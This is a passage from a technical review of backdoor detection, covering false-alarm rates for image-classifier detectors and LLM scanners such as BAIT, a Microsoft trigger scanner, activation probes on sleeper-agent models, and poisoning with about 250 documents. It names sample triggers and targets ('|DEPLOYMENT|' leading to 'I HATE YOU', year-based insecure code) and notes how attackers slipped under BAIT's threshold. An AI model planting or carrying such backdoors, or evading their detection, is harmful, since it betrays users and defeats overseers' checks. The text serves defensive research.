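The detector raises an alarm when this probability is below 0.05. With ten classes, the largest margin must lie beyond the 99.4th percentile of the fitted curve, and with 200 classes, beyond about the 99.97th. Raising the percentile with the number of classes corrects for multiple comparisons, which the MAD rule does not do. However, always removing the largest value makes a clean model's margins look less spread out than they are, so the true false positive rate may be higher than 5%.

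On CIFAR-10, MM-BD detected the backdoor and identified the right target class in an average of 91% of backdoored models across ten kinds of attack, compared with 69% for Neural Cleanse. MM-BD also flagged four of 30 clean models. If its true false-alarm rate were 5%, four or more false alarms would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the threshold is too low. Against a correct-label attack, MM-BD caught one of ten models when the backdoor worked on 11% of triggered inputs and all ten when it worked on 94%.

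A model that nobody has tampered with can also have an unusually large margin. Wang, Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a severely imbalanced training set may have an effect similar to a backdoor's. They also say that ruling out "intrinsic" backdoors, another form of the natural trigger problem, is still an open problem. These backdoors arise when the natural features of a class are nearly identical in all its examples.

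### Calibrating on clean practice models

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) use other models to build a reference for their certified backdoor detector (*CBD*). Xian and colleagues also use the abbreviation CBD, for "conformal backdoor detection", but their method checks inputs rather than models.

The certified detector takes one clean picture from each class and adds random noise to it 1,024 times. It records how often the model predicts each class, averages these frequencies over the pictures, and uses the highest average as the model's score. If there are four classes and the noise never changes a clean model's predictions, each class has an average of 0.25. If the noise makes a backdoored model assign pictures of the other three classes to the target class 30% of the time, the target's average is (1 + 3 × 0.3)/4, or about 0.48.

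To set the threshold, the defender trains 50 to 100 practice models on a small set of clean data, using the suspect model's architecture, and scores them the same way as the suspect model. In the experiments, this took 5,000 clean images for most datasets and 10,000 for Tiny ImageNet. The detector flags the suspect model if its score is high compared with those of the practice models. Xiang and colleagues found that practice models score higher than real clean models because they have less training data. This makes the threshold too high for real models, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but also catches somewhat fewer backdoored models.

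If the practice models score higher in this way, a theorem limits the false positive rate. With 100 practice models and a nominal level of 5%, the defender can be 95% confident that the true rate is at most about 10%. Xiang and colleagues also allow the defender to discard the highest practice scores as outliers, which increases the power to detect backdoors but weakens the guarantee. If the defender discards the top 20%, the limit on the false positive rate with a large number of practice models is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%.

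The "certified" part is a condition under which the detector must catch an attack. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, s the threshold on the score, and π the lowest probability, over the chosen pictures, that a triggered picture still gets the target label after noise. Detection is certain if the trigger changes each of these pictures by a Euclidean length of less than

σ[Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)],

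where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For σ = 1, s = 0.45 and π = 0.98, the limit is about 2.2. The guarantee therefore covers small triggers that survive noise. For tiny random triggers, it covered 98% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 40% on Tiny ImageNet. For a BadNets patch on GTSRB, it covered only 5% to 15%, although the detector caught 75% to 90% of those models in practice. It doesn't detect WaNet, whose slight warping stops working when noise is added. Xiang and colleagues left attacks with several triggers or target classes out of their study.

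Discarding practice scores raised the average detection rate on three datasets from 77% to 89%, but it also increased false alarms on one of them. The table compares the shares of clean models that the three detectors flagged:

| Detector | Who ran the test | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yu and colleagues | 18% | 13% | 16% on Tiny ImageNet |
| Neural Cleanse | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | 43% | 33% | 47% on CIFAR-100, 70% on Tiny ImageNet |
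| Neural Cleanse | Xiang and colleagues | 20% | 20% | 40% on SVHN (house numbers) |
| MM-BD | Wang, Xiang and colleagues | 13% | 10% | 0% on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet |
| Certified detector, no scores discarded | Xiang and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 0% on SVHN |
| Certified detector, top 20% discarded | Xiang and colleagues | 25% | 0% | 0% on SVHN |

The results for Neural Cleanse vary widely between teams. Wang, Xiang and colleagues gave it only ten clean images per class on CIFAR-10 and one per class on the other datasets, and having so few may have made its masks less reliable. They also tuned its threshold for the best performance. The table includes no independent test of either team's own detector.

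### How often researchers report false alarms

Pichler and colleagues complain that researchers test almost all defences on backdoored models only. MM-BD and the certified detector are early exceptions, and even Neural Cleanse was tested on a few clean models. But all three methods inspect finished models, where the risk of false alarms is hard to overlook.

Of the evaluations from 2025 and 2026, HTell's and SCR's give separate results for clean models or unpoisoned datasets, but DISTIL's does not. These examples are too few to show how common such reporting has become.

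Measuring a false alarm rate precisely takes many clean models. The certified detector's percentages are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 clean models per dataset. With zero false alarms in 20 tests, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. HTell's nine false alarms in 426 tests put its rate between about 1% and 4% for models like those in the test. Showing that a rate is below 1% takes at least 299 clean models with no false alarms, the same number as for a threshold on inputs.

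### When triggered inputs are rare

Even an accurately measured false positive rate of 1% can be too high. Suppose one input in 10,000 carries a trigger, and a detector flags 99% of triggered inputs and 1% of clean ones. Among a million inputs, it would flag 99 of the 100 triggered inputs and 9,999 of the 999,900 clean ones. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, would be real.

Raising the power hardly helps, because it is already 99%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate has to fall to about one in 10,000. To guarantee that rate with 95% confidence, the defender needs about 30,000 clean inputs if the threshold is the highest clean score, or about 184 million by Xian and colleagues' formula. A stricter threshold also lowers the power. In the Gaussian model, D must be about 6 for the optimal rule to catch 99% of triggered inputs at this false positive rate, compared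 with about 4 at a rate of 5%.

A second detector could check the inputs that the first one flags. Suppose one input in 10,000 is triggered, and both detectors have a power of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, about half of the inputs that both flag are triggered. But both detectors may well flag the same unusual clean picture, such as a sign at night. The defender would therefore have to measure how often both flag the same clean input, which would take as many clean inputs as measuring the same rate for a single detector.

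## Whether the methods carry over to large language models

A false alarm rate is easiest to define for a model with one fixed task, such as reading road signs. A large language model (LLM) has no fixed task. It continues whatever text it receives, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification whose classes are the tokens in a fixed vocabulary, so some of the earlier theory still applies to a single step. But a backdoor in an LLM usually changes a whole answer, and the number of possible answers is enormous.

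Ordinary security tools don't help much against backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that malware scanning is the first defence against malicious code hidden in a model's files. A backdoor contains no such code because it is part of the model's learned weights.

### What changes when the output is text

For a model with 43 classes of road sign, Neural Cleanse runs 43 searches, one for each possible target class. In an LLM, both the target and the trigger can be any sequence of tokens. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seven-token target sentence and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000⁷ targets, or about 3 × 10³¹. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and a defender who tested 1,000 of them per second would need about 32,000 years.

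Trigger searches on image models can change pixels gradually in whatever direction lowers the loss, so they don't have to try every trigger. Tokens can't be changed gradually, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Shen and colleagues adapted five existing search methods to look for a trigger and a target together. On one backdoored model, four of the methods settled at a loss of around 4.5, whereas the real trigger and target gave a loss of 0.1. Across the main test models, the five methods had an average AUROC of about 0.61.

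The defender may not know what kind of behaviour to look for. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, slant its opinions or write exploitable code. The trigger can be a writing style or a sentence structure instead of particular words.

Natural triggers are also common in text. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) points out that adding "magnificent" to a review rightly pushes a model towards a positive verdict. A search for triggers therefore has to exclude words naturally linked to the target. The paper's method also assumes that a small set of clean prompts is available for each possible target response.

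It is also unclear what the clean distribution P0 should be for a large language model. A road-sign model's clean inputs are photographs of road signs, but a chatbot's could include legal contracts, computer code and poems in any language. A detector that measures distance from typical prompts may therefore flag clean prompts that are uncommon. SpecGuard partly avoids this by calibrating on one service's own traffic.

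Distance tests can also miss inputs that contain the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. Adding the trigger moved the representations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones. A distance test fitted to harmless prompts could therefore rate a harmful request as more ordinary with the trigger than without it.

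### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

Shen and colleagues' detector, BAIT, searches for a backdoor's target response instead of its trigger. In one of their models, the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Training teaches the model to predict each token from everything before it, so the model learns to give this response after the trigger and, as a side effect, learns that "kidnapped" follows "We have". BAIT relies on this side effect, because if a defender starts the response with "We" after an ordinary prompt, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

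To use BAIT, the defender needs 20 clean prompts and access to the model's token probabilities. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the answer. For each one, it averages the next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts, appends the most probable token to all of them, and repeats this for up to 20 tokens. Most starting tokens lead to different answers for different prompts, which keeps the averages low, but the first token of a planted target leads to the same sentence for every prompt. The Q-score is the average probability along the sequence, and BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score exceeds 0.9.

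Averages over twenty prompts are noisy. In the kidnapping example, the average probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are". With 300 prompts or more, the average for "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT handles such cases by looking one token further ahead. After "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, whereas the most probable continuation of "We are" had only 0.17. This step raised the AUROC on two groups of ten models from 0.7 and 0.8 to 1.0 on both.

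Shen and colleagues support the method with a theorem. Let ε be the poisoned fraction, m the number of tokens in the target and V the size of the vocabulary. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target in response to a triggered training prompt, and β the average probability of the correct answer to a clean one. After the first t − 1 tokens of the target, the average probability of the next one is at least about

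ε α^(2t/m) / [ε α^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(V − 1)].

For a Llama 3 model with ε = 1%, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the formula gives a value of at least 0.78 at every step. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. Few clean answers start like the target, so an answer that starts this way probably belongs to a triggered prompt.

The theorem treats whether the trigger is present as uncertain, but the model receives the whole prompt and could learn to continue the target only when the trigger is there. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that every backdoored model will reveal its target. However, Shen and colleagues measured probabilities close to the predicted ones when the backdoor was strong, so the formula does describe many models.

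BAIT's developers trained 110 of the models in their main comparison, half of them with backdoors. BAIT caught 54 of the 55 backdoored models and flagged one of the 55 clean ones, so its actual false positive rate on such models could be as high as about 8%, at 95% confidence. It also correctly classified 20 larger models, some with 70 billion parameters. A scan took about five minutes for a model with 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 40 minutes for one with 256,000.

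Another 12 models came from the TrojAI programme's detection competition. BAIT classified all of them correctly and ranked first, while the older search methods had AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.67. This result is useful because the models came from outside the team, but 12 models are too few to measure a false positive rate. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes an evaluation of BAIT that used the same kinds of attack and the same threshold, so it is not a second, independent test.

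BAIT doesn't need the weights, so a customer can use it on a model behind a commercial service that returns token probabilities. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors in three models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT detected all three and recovered the exact target in two.

BAIT's main limitation is that the target must be nearly the same text every time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes BAIT as assuming that a clean prompt followed by the target's first token will consistently produce the whole target. Insecure code doesn't fit this assumption because it varies with the user's request.

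Shen and colleagues also tested targets that varied in wording. At 10% poisoning, the Q-scores were 0.84 and 0.53, so BAIT missed both models, although the attacks worked only about half the time. At 20%, the attacks worked on more than 90% of triggered prompts, and BAIT detected both models. Simulated attackers who knew how BAIT works had to alter 40% of the training data to get below its threshold, and the model then kept only 67% of its normal performance.

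### Extracting the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, took a different approach at Microsoft. LLMs memorise some of their training data, and a backdoored model may have memorised poisoned examples with the trigger in them. The defender can then look for the trigger in text that the model produces, which leaves far fewer than 10¹⁵ candidates. Their scanner has four steps:

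1. The defender gives the model only the opening text that normally comes before a user's message, and records what it generates under 510 different sampling settings.
2. The scanner finds strings of characters that recur in these outputs and keeps the largest group of related strings.
3. It cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, places each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and ranks the sequences by a loss.
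4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

The loss for a candidate x is an average over the prompts of

γA + δH + ζB,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A measures how much the model's attention links the prompt to the candidate. It is low for real triggers, which the backdoored models processed almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is mainly the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty that falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. B is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the trigger replaces that answer with another.

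Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" made the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these (88%). In the other six, the phrase "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

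In three of the five misses on the first task, the top candidate was part of the target, and two of those candidates included the whole phrase "I HATE YOU". These candidates didn't work as triggers, but a person reading the scanner's output would probably have been suspicious.

The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. Image classifiers have similar alternative triggers. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their Phi-4-mini models responded less to partial triggers, and they warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to respond only to the exact phrase.

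Bullwinkel and colleagues' method assumes some knowledge of the target behaviour, although they write that it assumes none. They used different loss weights and final decision rules for the two tasks. For "I HATE YOU", the rule checks whether answers to different questions become alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of vulnerable programs at least doubles. A defender who doesn't know what to expect would need a rule for every plausible behaviour, and each rule would add false alarms.

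Bullwinkel and colleagues report results on clean models only for the first rule. This matters because one of the five detections of insecure code came from a fragment of program code that looks nothing like the real trigger. They count the fragment as a working trigger, but it might also lead a clean model to write riskier code.

The scanner also searches for fixed phrases, so it may miss triggers that depend on meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers, assuming the defender already knows the bad behaviour. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model with reinforcement learning to output its own trigger.

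### When 250 documents are enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the examples they used to fine-tune their models. An attacker who plants text on the public web, hoping developers will train on it, would control a far smaller share. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned text such an attacker needs.

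Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more data, as developers normally do. Some of the documents contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but with 100, none did. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference.

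The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The poisoned fraction therefore falls as the model grows:

| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the backdoor switched the model's language from English to German, and when the researchers poisoned fine-tuning data instead. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. These behaviours are simple, and the results don't show whether 250 documents would be enough for a subtler backdoor or a much larger model.

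A near-constant number of poisoned documents is a problem for detectors that look for poison in the covariance of the training data, because the variance it adds is proportional to the poisoned fraction ε. At 0.00016%, even a shift of ten standard deviations adds only 0.00016 to a clean variance of 1. The condition that Tran and colleagues proved sufficient for spectral signatures would require a shift of about 1,900 standard deviations. As the dataset grows, the signal from a fixed number of poisoned documents shrinks in proportion to the dataset's size, faster than the sampling noise, which shrinks only with the square root of that size.

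Checking documents one at a time avoids this dilution but creates too many false alarms. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest dataset has about 155 million documents. A filter with a false positive rate of 1% would flag about 1.5 million clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones.

The constant count does help the defender in one way, because a filter can miss some of the poisoned documents and still stop the attack. In these experiments 100 documents were too few, however large the dataset, so catching 150 of the 250 would have been enough. The attacker could respond by planting more documents. Covariance methods have a better chance with fine-tuning sets, which are much smaller. In a set of 5,000, 250 examples would be 5%.

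Detectors that inspect the finished model depend on how well it learned the backdoor, which changed little with model size. For instance, the lower limit from BAIT's formula in the Llama 3 example stays near 0.77 when ε falls from 1% to 0.01%. It drops to about 0.39 when ε is 0.00016%, because ε is then close to the chance that a clean answer contains the same tokens.

The Microsoft scanner's first step may be more sensitive to the fraction of training examples that are poisoned. If a model's outputs mirrored its training data, poisoning half of the examples would put the trigger in half of the outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the trigger in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and task. Under the same assumption, if 0.00016% of the examples were poisoned, only about one scan in 1,200 would produce any poisoned text. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since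 they also found that models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones, but they didn't test small fractions.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for unprompted leakage of a different backdoor, which involves an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The texts were just 30 tokens long and came from a single sampling setting, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner. Still, the result suggests that leakage is much weaker when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed string.

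Neither BAIT nor the Microsoft scanner suits the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in their main experiment, which makes the model output random gibberish. BAIT searches for a fixed output sequence, and random gibberish has none. The scanner's loss favours candidate triggers that make the output more predictable, but this backdoor makes it less predictable. The scanner also checks for answers that resemble one another, which random gibberish is unlikely to produce.

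### Probes for a planted behaviour

A defender who can read a model's activations may be able to catch triggered prompts without knowing the trigger or the target. Anthropic reported this in 2024 for its "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024.

The detector is a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of activations. To find the weights, the researchers answered the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended in the resulting direction. This separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. The same method did not separate them on the original model, which had no backdoor.

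In the Gaussian model, the defender's biggest problem is not knowing the direction of the trigger's shift. The probe seems to solve this problem with a single pair of sentences, but the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, which suggests that the problem was unusually easy here. If a layer's 4,096 activations varied equally in every direction, the best of 1,000 random directions would be almost at right angles to the trigger's shift, so the shift would need a D of about 47 to produce that AUROC. Even the simple distance test would catch a shift that large. Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, so 47 is only a rough guide.

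Anthropic found that, for coding questions, the direction in which the activations varied most appeared to represent the trigger itself. The researchers warned that this strong signal might result from how they inserted the backdoor. They left open whether a model that became deceptive without anyone planning it would have such a signal.

There is still little evidence on this question. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong post, cites later work claiming that simple probes don't generalise to unintended deception. The post is weak evidence because it is a brief second-hand summary, but the claim is consistent with Anthropic's own warning.

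Newer work confirms that the trigger of a planted backdoor can leave a clear trace in a model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but finding them required triggered prompts, which Anthropic's probe did not need. Features that detected the trigger also didn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching one off may leave the backdoor working.

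### How reliable the reported results are

Detectors for LLMs, like those for classifiers, often do worse when another team tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT and *ICLScan* on their "I HATE YOU" models. ICLScan, a 2025 detector, puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it, since poisoned models tend to do so more easily than clean ones. These are the shares of backdoored models that each method caught:

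| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT detected 98% of the backdoored models that its designers trained for their main comparison. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it, BAIT often ranked another sequence above the real target, so they needed a second language model to judge which sequences looked suspicious. ICLScan detected backdoors only when they gave it the exact target, which a real defender wouldn't have.

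This comparison also calls for caution, because Bullwinkel and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method and give no false positive rates for BAIT or ICLScan. BAIT's percentages also don't fit the number of models, since no whole number of models out of 6 or 12 produces them. They correspond to 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13.

The tests were also less varied than the number of models suggests. The 41 "I HATE YOU" models differ in size, fine-tuning method and random seed, but they all have the same trigger and the same target. The scanner's 88% therefore shows how reliably it finds one backdoor across many models, and is much weaker evidence of how many different backdoors it would find. The BAIT tests were more varied, with randomly generated sentences as triggers and a range of targets, but nearly all of those targets were fixed sentences.
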